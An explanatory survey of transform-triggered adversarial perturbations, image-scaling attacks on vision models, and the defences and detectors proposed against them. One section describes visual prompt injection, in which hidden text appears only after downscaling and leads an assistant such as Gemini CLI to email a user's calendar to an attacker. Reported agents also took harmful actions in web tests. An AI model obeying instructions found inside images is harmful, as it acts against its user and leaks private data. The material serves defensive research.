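# Defences against image perturbations triggered by transforms, and what can be certified

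## What is a transform-triggered perturbation, and how does it differ from a backdoor?

A transform-triggered perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a computer-vision model err once someone resizes, compresses, blurs or brightens the image. Until then the model answers correctly, and afterwards it makes an error the attacker chose. The model can be an ordinary one that nobody has tampered with. Such perturbations are a recent kind of adversarial example, which is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err.

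Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier f takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. The list usually comes from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, such as "tabby cat" and "desktop computer". A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (a common input size) is a grid of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. The attacker adds a second grid of the same shape, the perturbation δ, so that the classifier receives x + δ.

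To keep the change hard to see, the attacker keeps the perturbation within a budget ε. The budget usually limits the maximum norm ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any value in the grid. A budget of 8/255 means that no pixel value changes by more than 8 of its 255 levels. But all 150,528 values may change by that much, and many tiny changes that push the model's output in the same direction can add up to a large effect.

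An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker picked, which is far harder when there are 1,000 labels. The success rate of either attack is the share of attacked images on which it works.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them directly to compute a perturbation. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, and usually works on a surrogate, another model for the same task, hoping that the perturbation will also work on the target. Perturbations often do transfer this way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, treat this as the more critical side of the vulnerability because the attacker needs no knowledge of the target.

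Preprocessing is the set of operations that a system applies to every input image before passing it to the model. Zou, Liu and colleagues point out in *CAA* (2026) that resizing is almost unavoidable, because most networks accept only one input size. JPEG compression is just as common, since people store and send most photographs in that format. Each of these operations is a transform T(x; θ), where θ is its setting, such as a scaling factor, blur width or JPEG quality. Designers of vision systems treat these transforms as harmless, which is mostly true for clean images.

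### From perturbations that survive every transform to perturbations that need one

The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent. It relies on the loss L, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from a given label. Engineers train a model by adjusting its weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image, repeating one update many times:

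δ ← Π_ε( δ − α · sign( ∇_δ L(f(x + δ), y\*) ) )

Here y\* is the target label. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇_δ L gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss for that label. The attacker moves each value by a small fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π_ε then cuts back any value that exceeds the budget, and the next round starts from there.

Images made this way are fragile. Researchers at OpenAI perturbed a photograph of a cat until the classifier Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored "tabby cat" as the top label. This is a serious problem for an attacker who wants an image to work after a camera, a website or a phone has processed it, and early research tried to solve it. OpenAI optimised the image against a large collection of classifiers that each rescaled the input at random before labelling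 it, rather than against a single classifier. The resulting image was adversarial at every scale in the chosen range. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the same procedure produced an image that stayed adversarial under those as well.

This approach is called expectation over transformation. The attacker picks a single target y\* and minimises the average of L(f(T(x + δ; θ)), y\*) over random settings θ. It remains an active line of work. For example, *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that existing attacks degrade badly under minor disturbances.

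Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transformation-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, turned the aim around. They gave up on one answer that holds for every setting and assigned each setting an answer of its own. The attacker writes down a list of pairs, a setting θ_i with a label y_i, and looks for one perturbation that satisfies all of them:

minimise over δ: Σ_i L( f(T(x + δ; θ_i)), y_i ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

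Projected gradient descent solves this in the same way as before. At each step, the attacker transforms the perturbed image once per setting, adds up the losses and follows the gradient of the sum back through both the model and the transform. Gradients must therefore be able to pass through the transform. They can pass through resizing by interpolation but not through JPEG compression, which rounds numbers, although a smooth approximation of the rounding works well enough.

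The objective doesn't require y_i to be a wrong label. If the attacker pairs the untransformed image with its true label and the half-size image with a false one, the perturbation takes effect only at half size. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with images that a classifier labels correctly at their original scale and mislabels at half and double scale. They show the same for gamma correction, which brightens or darkens an image by raising its pixel values to a power γ (correct at γ = 1, wrong at 0.5 and 2), and for JPEG compression (correct without it, wrong at qualities 80 and 20).

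The journal version, *Transform-Triggered Adversarial Examples* by Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Its title replaces "transformation-dependent" with "transform-triggered", which emphasises the comparison with backdoors.

### How well it works on undefended models

The main experiment in the 2024 preprint used 1,000 ImageNet-like images from a public attack competition, a white-box attacker and a budget of 10/255. For each transform, Tan and colleagues fixed three settings and randomly assigned each a different wrong label, so a single perturbation had to produce three specified errors. The models were four convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and InceptionV3) and two vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives targeted success in per cent, averaged over the three settings.

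| Transform and settings | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | InceptionV3 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling: 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 84.0 | 88.1 | 70.1 |
| Blur width: 0.5, 1.5, 3.0 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 98.9 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 68.8 |
| Gamma: 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 89.9 | 93.7 | 86.5 |
| JPEG quality: 20, 50, 80 | 98.2 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 80.6 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

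Attacks usually succeeded least often at the harshest settings. On ViT-L-32, the success rate was 87.7% at a blur width of 0.5 and 54.3% at 3.0, as one would expect if heavy blurring removes part of the perturbation along with the photograph's detail.

Tan and colleagues repeated the test at 8/255 on eight models, this time targeting the three labels with the lowest predicted probability for each image. ResNet50 averaged 96.2% for scaling, 97.4% for blur, 99.7% for gamma and 95.0% for JPEG. The scaling result on ViT-L-32 rose from 70.1% to 76.4% despite the smaller budget and harder targets, so differences of a few points between runs probably mean little.

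Transforms also cause errors without any attacker. At half size, ResNet50 labelled only 69.2% of the clean images correctly, and InceptionV3 29.3%. Counting every misclassification would therefore attribute to the attack many errors that the resizing caused. Measuring targeted success largely avoids this problem, because an accidental error seldom matches the one label out of a thousand that the attacker chose beforehand.

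The table shows that the perturbation can control the answer. It does not measure dormancy, since all three labels were wrong and the perturbation was meant to be active at every setting. Another experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closer to measuring dormancy. They optimised perturbations for two triggering settings of each transform, with a random target at each, and then checked how often an ordinary ResNet50 gave the perturbed image, before any transform, the same label as the clean one. For scaling, the label stayed the same in 94.0% of cases, and resizing to 0.5 or 1.5 times then changed it in 99.7% and 100% of them, respectively. Before any transform, the label stayed the same in 74.4% of cases for JPEG, 9.0% for gamma and none for blur.

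A perturbation triggered by resizing was nearly always dormant at the original size, while one triggered by blur never was. This is likely because the optimisation did not require the untransformed image to be classified correctly, since the description of these runs mentions targets only for the triggering settings. Resizing recomputes every pixel, and a pattern made for one size tends to fail at another, as the cat picture showed. A blur of width 0.5 hardly alters the image, and changing the brightness leaves the pattern in place, so a perturbation that works after either transform also works before it. Dormancy seems to be almost automatic with resizing but to need explicit optimisation with the other transforms.

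A single perturbation can hold more than three targets. Tan and colleagues added settings, each with a random label, up to a total of 25. Success fell as they added more, at a rate that depended on the transform and the model. Scaling and JPEG worked with more targets than blur and gamma, and ResNet50 with more than ViT-L-16. On one older consumer graphics card, computing a perturbation took only 2.6 seconds per image with three targets and 8.7 seconds with ten. The computation does have to be iterative. At 8/255, an older single-step gradient method reached 0.13% success for scaling on ResNet50, compared with 96.1% for projected gradient descent.

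The idea extends to other transforms and other tasks. On ResNet50, perturbations keyed to whether the image is upright, mirrored or upside down averaged 99.8% success, and those keyed to a simulated change of viewing angle averaged 99.5%. Tan and colleagues also tested object detectors, which draw boxes around things in a scene. They took 500 photographs, each with three kinds of object, and tried to make one kind disappear at each of three scales. At 10/255, this hid on average between 66% and 80% of the intended objects on four detectors, but only 22% on DETR, a transformer-based detector. Success varied widely with scale. On the detector YOLOv3, the attack hid 97% of the intended objects at half scale and 32% at one and a half times. The researchers also built images in which objects are detectable in the original picture but not after someone zooms in, sharpens or brightens it.

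Precise control over which setting triggers which target depends on knowing the model. When Tan and colleagues varied a transform across its range on the model they had attacked, the loss for each target was lowest at exactly the setting assigned to it. On a model they had not used, the losses for the different targets rose and fell together. Optimising over a range of settings, such as all scales from 0.9 to 1.1, instead of a single value improved transfer. At 8/255, perturbations made with that range on ResNet50 produced the chosen label on other convolutional models in 29% to 63% of cases. With scales around 0.5, the figures were 12% to 40%. Untargeted transfer looks much stronger, up to 96.9% for InceptionV3 at about half scale, but InceptionV3 already misclassifies seven in ten clean images at that scale.

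Researchers still do not understand well why one small pattern can carry several instructions. Tan and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work and call for closer study of how transforms alter the features and frequencies a model uses.

### An attacking part and a hiding part

Zou and colleagues achieved dormancy in another way, with a method they call the camouflaged adversarial attack. It relies on the tendency of both resizing and JPEG compression to discard fine detail. In an image, low frequencies are the broad, smooth variations, and high frequencies are the fine detail, where values change sharply from one pixel to the next. Shrinking an image averages the fine detail away, and JPEG saves space largely by storing it less precisely.

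A perturbation can therefore combine a low-frequency layer that makes the model err with a high-frequency layer that cancels that effect. The model gives the correct label as long as both layers are present, but preprocessing removes the high-frequency layer and leaves the low-frequency one.

Suppose the attacking layer adds 4 to each of two neighbouring pixels, and the hiding layer adds 8 to the left one and subtracts 8 from the right one. The total change is +12 on the left and −4 on the right. If a resizing routine then averages the two pixels into one, the merged pixel changes by (12 − 4)/2 = +4. The hiding layer has cancelled out, leaving only the attacking layer's change. Real resizing and compression don't remove the hiding layer completely, and this was the main difficulty that Zou and colleagues had to solve.

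Their attacker is black-box and knows neither the target model nor the exact preprocessing. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success if it appears only after preprocessing. The perturbation added to an image x has an attacking part a and a hiding part h. The attacking part is meant to make the loss L(f(P(x + a + h)), y) as large as possible, where f is the target model, P the preprocessing and y the true label. The hiding part is meant to make L(g(x + a + h), y) as small as possible, where g is a second model that inspects the image before preprocessing. Together, the two parts must stay within a budget of 16/255, which is larger than the budgets in the experiments above.

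Attempts to optimise both parts at once gave poor results, so Zou and colleagues optimised them in two stages. They first trained a generator, a network that produces attacking perturbations, on images that they resized and compressed by random amounts. During training they added fine detail taken from the photograph, so that the attacking part would work despite any grain that survives preprocessing. They then searched for a hiding part for each image. The search compares features, the values that an image produces in a middle layer of the surrogate model. Before preprocessing, the doctored image's features should resemble those of the clean photograph, and after preprocessing, those of the image with the attacking part alone. The two parts end up at different frequencies because one must survive preprocessing and the other must not, although neither stage assigns frequencies to them. The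 frequency spectra of the finished images confirm this division.

Improving one part of the perturbation weakens the other. Zou and colleagues varied how long the search for the hiding part ran, in tests on nine ordinary and three adversarially trained models. With no search, the attack succeeded after preprocessing in 92.8% of cases, but only 7.2% of the images were classified correctly beforehand. Ten steps of search raised correct classification to 37.2% and lowered attack success to 91.6%. With the standard 100 steps, over 97% of the images were classified correctly before preprocessing on the surrogate model, but only a little over 63% were on average across ordinary models. Dormancy transfers less well than the attack does, and on an unfamiliar model more than a third of these images may already be misclassified before preprocessing triggers the attack.

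In exchange, the perturbations of Zou and colleagues respond to the loss of fine detail in general, whereas those of Tan and colleagues respond to particular settings. Zou and colleagues found that changing the JPEG quality or the image size hardly affected their attack's success. They also sent 100 images per attack to commercial image-recognition services run by Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, whose preprocessing is secret, and counted a success when the true label was missing from the service's top five. Their method did better than the six established attacks they compared it with. A variant whose hiding part could exceed the budget did worse on these services, and they suggest this may be because preprocessing failed to remove all of the hiding part.

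If a system performs neither resizing nor compression, nothing activates the perturbation. The attacker can apply the transform before sending the image, but the system then receives an ordinary adversarial example with no dormant phase.

### Image-scaling attacks and backdoors

An image-scaling attack is also triggered when a system resizes an image, but it exploits the resizing routine rather than weaknesses in the model. The attacker builds a picture that turns into a visibly different picture at the smaller size. The model may then label the new picture correctly, and the error is in assuming that the label describes the original. When Zou and colleagues compared the two attacks, resizing visibly turned the scaling attack's image into an entirely different one but caused no noticeable change in their own. Inspecting the resized image that the model receives therefore exposes an image-scaling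 attack but does little against a transform-triggered perturbation.

An attacker puts a backdoor in a model by interfering with its training, so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's label whenever an input contains a trigger, typically a small fixed pattern. Zou and colleagues describe the backdoor attacker as having access to the training data, the training process and the weights, none of which their own attacker needs for the target model. Tan and colleagues likewise present their method as a simple alternative to a backdoor, because the response to the trigger comes from a perturbation in the image and the model is unchanged.

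A backdoor works on any image that carries the trigger, but only in the poisoned model, so replacing that model with a cleanly trained one removes it. A transform-triggered perturbation works only on images to which an attacker has added it. The model is already clean, so replacing it with a clean copy does not stop the attack.

A transform can trigger either kind of attack, so the trigger alone is not enough to tell them apart. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which JPEG compression triggered a backdoor that attackers had planted during training. They also mention that someone could add camouflaged images to public datasets, where they would pass inspection as harmless but corrupt models trained on them.

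## What stops attacks that exploit image resizing itself?

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues introduced the image-scaling attack, in which a picture turns into a different one when software shrinks it. The attacker needs to know the resizing algorithm and the output size, but doesn't need the model or its training data. Popular software offers only a few algorithms and popular models accept only a few sizes, so an attacker can easily guess both, or work them out by sending test images to the system.

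Resizing that gives every pixel equal weight stops this attack in its original form. Most other defences fail once an attacker combines resizing with an adversarial perturbation. Neither equal weighting nor filtering helps when the hidden content is text drawn in the broad light and dark areas of a scene.

### Why a few pixels can decide the result

A resizing routine computes each pixel of the smaller image as a weighted average of the pixels inside a window on the original. The set of weights is the kernel, and its width σ is the number of pixels it spans. For the next output pixel, the routine moves the window by the scaling ratio β, which is the original width divided by the new width. If β is larger than σ, the routine never uses the pixels that fall between windows.

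Nearest-neighbour resizing has a kernel one pixel wide. When it reduces an image from 2,240 to 224 pixels a side, the scaling ratio β is 10, so it copies one pixel from each 10-by-10 block and discards the other 99. The output depends on only 50,176 of the original's 5,017,600 pixels. An attacker who overwrites those pixels fully controls the small image while leaving 99% of the original unchanged.

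Suppose a block of 100 pixels is a uniform light grey of 200, and the attacker wants the output pixel to be a dark 50. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker only has to lower one pixel by 150, and dark dots at one in every hundred pixels are hard to notice. Area averaging takes the mean of all 100 pixels, so the attacker must lower their sum by 15,000, either by darkening every pixel by 150 or by turning 75 of them black. Both changes make the hidden picture visible at full size.

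Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, identified this relation between kernel and ratio as the root cause. They showed that the share r of pixels that can affect the result obeys

r ≤ (σ_h · σ_v) / (β_h · β_v)

where h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. The attacker can lower r simply by supplying a larger image. In signal processing, the false pattern that appears when someone samples a fine pattern too sparsely is called aliasing, and an image-scaling attack is aliasing that the attacker has designed. To find the smallest change Δ that turns a source image S into a target image T, the attacker solves

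minimise ‖Δ‖₂², subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ε is the small error the attacker tolerates in the resized image, not a limit on the perturbation. Resizing multiplies the image by fixed matrices, so a standard quadratic-programming solver can find the perturbation column by column, without any neural network.

The table shows the largest percentage of pixels that can affect the result of a tenfold reduction. We calculated these values by applying the formula to the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found in the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0.

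| Algorithm | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Bicubic | 16 | 16 | 100 |
| Area averaging | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Pillow widens its kernel as the scaling ratio grows, while the other two libraries keep theirs fixed, so "bilinear" resizing can be much safer in one library than in another.

### Safer resizing and repaired pixels

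Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 ImageNet photographs with the classifier VGG19, at reductions of between two and ten times. To succeed, an attack had to give the resized image the target picture's label and keep the full-size image looking like the source. Attacks met the first condition for nearly every image and library, with a low of 87% for Pillow's bilinear routine. Whether they met the second depended on the kernel. Most images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow at reductions of more than five times fooled the 36 people who inspected them, but those made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic routines never did.

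The researchers then designed attacks for the safer routines. Against Pillow, they limited how many pixels the attack could change freely, to keep it inconspicuous. The rate at which it produced the target label fell to 0% for bilinear and 0.83% for bicubic. Against area averaging, they tried both spreading the change over each block and overwriting as few pixels as possible. Both versions always produced the target label and always left the hidden picture visible. The similarity between source and attack image averaged 8.6 and 6.7 decibels, where 25 or more is a close match. (The grey block above would score 24.6 under nearest-neighbour resizing and 4.6 under area averaging.) Choosing the source photograph that best suited each target raised the averages only to 16 and 12.

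Area averaging is slower than nearest-neighbour resizing and can blur detail that the model needs. It also dilutes the attacker's pixels without removing them, so the model no longer gives the attacker's label but sometimes still gives a wrong one.

For systems that must keep a vulnerable resizing routine, Quiring and colleagues proposed repairing the image first. The defender knows which pixels the routine will use, so a filter can replace each one with the median of its neighbourhood, leaving out any other pixels the routine will use. An attacker has to change about half of the neighbourhood to control the median, and people can see that change. A version that needs less computation uses a random neighbour instead of the median.

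The median and random filters both stopped every standard attack. With the median filter, VGG19 also recovered the original photograph's label for at least 99.6% of the attacked images, compared with 88% to 98% for the random filter. On unaltered images, the median filter reduced correct answers by about 1% and the random filter by 2% to 11%. Attacks designed to pass the median filter began to work only when they could change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, and changing 20% already left obvious traces.

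### Detecting a doctored image

Prevention removes the hidden picture without revealing that anyone tried to plant one. People who check public image collections, or who run a closed product whose resizing routine they can't replace, need a detector. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combines three tests. The first shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. The second replaces each pixel with the lowest value nearby, which brings out the embedded dots. The third counts bright points in the image's frequency spectrum. The researchers set the thresholds on one image collection and tested the detector on another. Together, the tests were 99.9% accurate when the defender knew the attack algorithm and 99.8% accurate when the defender didn't, and they took less than 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer.

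Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, found that parts of this detector worked much less well on more varied images. They used 585 clean photographs and, for each of seven combinations of library and algorithm, 585 attacked ones. They set each threshold so that about 1% of clean images would raise a false alarm. The spectrum test did no better than guessing. It reported an attack whenever the spectrum had more than one peak, but ordinary photographs can have several too, for example when they show a car's radiator grille.

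Their own frequency method looks for peaks in the image's spectrum only where an attack must produce them. The pixels that determine the resized image lie on a regular grid, so changing them adds a periodic pattern whose frequencies depend on the image sizes. When an image is reduced from 2,240 to 224 pixels, the peaks fall every 224 positions from the centre of the spectrum. One version of the method measures the distance from the strongest peak in each region to its expected position, and another measures how strongly the expected positions stand out. Their spatial methods work on the pixels directly, and the simplest repairs the image with the median filter and checks how much has changed.

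The table gives average accuracy in per cent, where 50 is chance. In the first column the attack replaces the whole resized image. In the second it adds only a 225-pixel black square, like those attackers use as backdoor triggers in poisoned training data.

| Method | Whole image | Small square |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency: distance of peaks from expected places | 100.0 | 81.0 |
| Frequency: strength at expected places | 99.9 | 89.8 |
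| Spatial: median repair, whole image compared | 99.8 | 50.2 |
| Spatial: repair compared patch by patch | 96.5 | 76.4 |
| Decamouflage: shrink and enlarge (squared error) | 98.5 | 49.7 |
| Decamouflage: lowest value nearby (structural similarity) | 85.2 | 49.8 |
| Decamouflage: spectrum | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The frequency methods did best in both columns, but only against attackers who did not take them into account. An attacker can add faint false peaks elsewhere in the spectrum, although this slightly reduces the image's brightness and contrast. Doing so cut the distance method's accuracy on whole images to 61.9%, and 99.3% of the attacks still worked. Damping the expected peaks cut the other frequency method's accuracy to 63.1%, but attack success fell to 83.7%.

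In their 2023 study, Quiring and colleagues conclude that the spatial methods withstand such attackers, but they did not test this with new attacks. They argue that enlarging an image uses every pixel, so a hidden picture revealed by shrinking can't disappear again, and the median filter had already withstood adaptive attacks in 2020. The argument is good when an attack changes the whole image, but weaker for small changes, because an attacker might spread a trigger over several patches, which the researchers left for future work. They recommend running both kinds of detector together.

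### Combining resizing with an adversarial perturbation

All these defences assume that the attacker wants to hide a complete, unrelated picture, or at least a visible pattern. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) instead hid an adversarial perturbation in the pixels that determine the resized image, which requires much smaller changes.

Gao and colleagues considered a black-box attacker who receives only the final label for each image sent. Existing attacks of this kind repeatedly add random noise to an image and use changes in the label to estimate which direction leads to an error. Gao and colleagues instead generated the noise at the small size and projected it back through the resizing routine onto the large image, so each trial concentrated on pixels that affect the resized image.

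The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 672 by 672 pixels, which OpenCV's bilinear routine reduced to 224 by 224 for a ResNet-50 classifier. Perturbation size was the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) divided by the scaling ratio, to make images of different sizes comparable. With 20,000 queries and perturbations limited to 1.0 on this measure, the established HopSkipJump attack succeeded on 53% of images when it attacked the classifier alone. Exploiting the resizing step with the new way of generating noise raised this to 90%. Attacking the same large images without the new noise gave only 60%.

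The median filter lowered the attacker's success rate from 90% to 67%, which is still higher than the attacker achieved with no resizing step to exploit. The filter works better against a hidden photograph, which needs large changes to pixel values, than against an adversarial perturbation, which needs only small ones. For example, if nine neighbouring pixels have the values 96 to 104, their median is 100. To move the median to 200, an attacker must raise five of them by about 100 each. To move it to 102, the attacker only needs to raise the 100 and the 101 to 102.

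Gao and colleagues also had to adapt their search to the median filter, because changing a single pixel often leaves the median unchanged, and the query then gives the attacker no information. Without that adaptation, the attack's success rate was 34%, and the filter would have looked like a sound defence.

The three tests from Decamouflage failed as well. The attacked images had about the same distortion scores as clean ones, and their spectra lacked the peaks that the test looks for. Of the five defences, only the random filter held up, even when the attacker had full access to the model. On average, picking a random neighbour weights all neighbours equally, so no pixel has outsized influence on the resized image. This supports the original diagnosis that uneven weighting is the weakness to remove. However, equal weighting removes only the extra advantage that the attacker gains from resizing,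 and the classifier remains vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples.

The attack also worked on Tencent's commercial image-analysis service. With 3,000 queries per image, costing $1.18, it succeeded on 51.7% of images at a perturbation budget of 2.0, compared with 21.8% for the version that ignored resizing.

Concentrating a perturbation in a few pixels is an advantage only under the ℓ2 norm, because it reduces the perturbation's total size but not its maximum norm, which Tan and colleagues and Zou and colleagues limit. Their perturbations do not depend on pixels that resizing ignores, so fixing the resizing routine is unlikely to remove them. The 2023 detectors have not yet been tested even against the attack of Gao and colleagues, which Quiring and colleagues left out because it depends on the model.

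### Instructions that appear after resizing

When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the first defences in August 2020, the computer scientist Konrad Rieck said nobody had yet reported a real attack. The targets at the time were mainly classifiers. Attackers have more to gain from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. An image can contain written instructions, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. This is a form of prompt injection, and it becomes dangerous when the model can send messages or open files.

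In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, that an image can hide instructions from the user that appear only when the image is resized. In its main demonstration, a user gives a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The software shrinks the picture, text appears in it, and the assistant follows the text by emailing the user's calendar entries to the attacker. It sends them through a connector from the automation company Zapier, whose default configuration approved every action without asking.

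The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the agent product Genspark. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size image while the model received a downscaled version. These were demonstrations on selected systems, with no success rates given.

The attack uses the 2019 technique with text as the target image. Against bicubic resizing, the attacker picks a picture with large dark areas and brightens the pixels that the kernel weights most. When the picture is shrunk, the dark areas turn red, except for the parts the attacker left unaltered, which form black letters. Trail of Bits first had to identify each product's resizing routine, which it did by sending test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. It released a tool, Anamorpher, that produces the attack images. A talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing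 Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the idea to audio processing and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) automates the search for an attack image with a program that alters an image, sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash and uses the reply to choose the next alteration. A simple search that keeps only improvements succeeded in 87 of 100 trials, and a genetic algorithm, which recombines the best candidates, succeeded in 91. The success rate stayed between 84% and 93% across five user prompts.

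These rates are weak evidence about hidden instructions. They come from one model and 20 images, and the abstract gives a different rate, 84.5%, along with a 32.1% baseline that is missing from the results section. The reported number of calls to the model per trial (12.5 for the simple search) is lower than the number of rounds (23.4), although each round requires a reply. Above all, the study has no control in which the model received the same images at full size, so readers cannot tell whether resizing revealed an instruction or the alteration would have confused the model at any size.

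Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, built that control into their definition of success. An attack counted only if the model failed to report the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk to 64 by 64. They used an image generator to draw textured scenes, such as foliage, woven fabric or reptile scales, that followed the shapes of the hidden letters, rather than altering existing photographs. They kept the images that met the condition on one model, Qwen2.5-VL, trained the generator further on those and repeated the cycle. They then fixed a set of 300 images, combining 30 instructions with 10 scenes, before showing any to the four target models. The table gives success rates in per cent.

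| Target model | Off-the-shelf generator (QR-Monster) | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 60.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 47.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 41.1 | 58.8 |

The effect depends on extreme shrinking. The average fell to 17.7% at 128 pixels a side, 6.9% at 224 and 5.6% at 336. A system that reduces images to 64 pixels would be unusual, and Zhao and colleagues call that size a stress test.

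An agent can also read a hidden instruction without obeying it. The researchers placed the images on web pages that two AI agents had to navigate. The agent based on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.7% of runs, compared with 37.3% for baseline images. It took a harmful action in only 4.0% of runs, compared with 2.3% for baseline images. For the GPT-4o agent, harmful actions rose from 1.7% to 3.7%.

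### Protecting systems that act on images

The defences that work against the original attack barely affected this one. Zhao and colleagues tested them on a separate set of 100 images with a small Qwen model. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% of the time with either area averaging or median filtering. Blurring, JPEG compression followed by area averaging, and randomly masking parts of the image also made no real difference.

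This is probably because the attack doesn't use aliasing. It puts the letters in the broad light and dark areas of the scene, where texture distracts from them at full size. Averaging removes the texture and keeps the letters, much as squinting does. Equal weighting therefore works against content hidden in a few pixels, but not against content that every pixel helps to form.

Comparing an image with smaller versions of itself works better, because the comparison doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the text. *Chameleon* proposes such a check but doesn't test it. Zhao and colleagues built one, ScaleGuard, in which a model transcribes the text in the full-size image and in nine reduced copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text that is missing at full size appears consistently in the copies. On 70 new attack images, it cut the attack's success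 rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the researchers trained the attack generator on images that had evaded ScaleGuard, it still cut the success rate on 40 further images from 42.5% to 15.0%.

ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 clean images in these tests, but that is too few to show that false alarms are rare. One round of adaptation is also a weak test, and running a model ten times per image takes a lot of computation. The absolute success rates depend heavily on what counts as recovering the text. Under a stricter rule, the attack succeeded 15.7% of the time without the defence, instead of 61.4%, and ScaleGuard reduced this to 5.7%.

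Trail of Bits recommends that systems limit the size of uploads and not shrink images at all. It advises against relying on a safer resizing algorithm. A size limit helps only if the system doesn't resize the images it accepts, because the images from Zhao and colleagues are only 512 pixels on each side and would pass most limits. Where resizing is unavoidable, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the image exactly as the model receives it, even in command-line tools. This would expose both kinds of hidden text if the user looks at the image.

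Its strongest recommendation is that instructions in an image should never be able to start a sensitive action, such as sending calendar data, unless the user explicitly confirms it. This limits the damage however the instructions reached the model, and would have interrupted the Gemini CLI attack.

Google appears to be the only affected vendor to have responded publicly. According to AllMind AI, a market-news service, Google acknowledged the research but said the risk arises only when a user has manually disabled security safeguards, and that the default configuration is not vulnerable. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration of the Zapier connector. Both statements can be true if Gemini CLI asks for confirmation by default and the connector's settings switch that off. However, a user who accepts those settings may not realise that they have disabled anything. For its Workspace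 products, Google lists user confirmation as one of its general defences against prompt injection, along with cleaning web addresses and restricting which tools an assistant may use in sequence.

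## Can a detector find the perturbation while it is dormant?

A detector decides whether a system should accept an image. Transform-triggered perturbations are an unusual target because the model still classifies the image correctly when it arrives. Zou and colleagues found that most of their perturbed images passed a detector that examined them before preprocessing. A detector has much more evidence to use if it examines the image after preprocessing or compares the model's answers across several transformed copies. But an attacker who knows which copies it compares can design the perturbation to evade the comparison, and a detector that flags every disagreement will also reject many clean photographs.

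### One version of the image, or several

Many detectors inspect a single version of the image. They compute statistics of its pixels, or of the features it produces inside the model, and reject the image if those statistics differ too much from those of clean images.

Other detectors compare the model's answers to two or more versions. The best-known method is feature squeezing, proposed by Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*. The detector makes a simplified copy of the image, by reducing the number of colour levels or by smoothing neighbouring pixels, and gives both versions to the model. A follow-up paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), writes the score as

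score = ‖g(x) − g(squeeze(x))‖₁

where g(x) is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. The score adds up the absolute changes in all these probabilities. It is 0 when the two lists are identical and 2 when they have nothing in common, and the detector rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the model gives a clean photograph a 90% probability of being a tabby cat, and its squeezed copy 85%. If the missing 5% goes to other labels, the score is 0.1. Now suppose an adversarial image gets 95% for "desktop computer" and 3% for "tabby cat", and squeezing changes these to 10% and 80%. The score is then about 1.7.

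Xu and colleagues designed the method for images that the model mislabels at first and labels correctly once squeezing has damaged the perturbation. If squeezing activates a transform-triggered perturbation, the model instead labels the image correctly at first and wrongly after squeezing. The score ignores the direction of the change, so it would be just as high.

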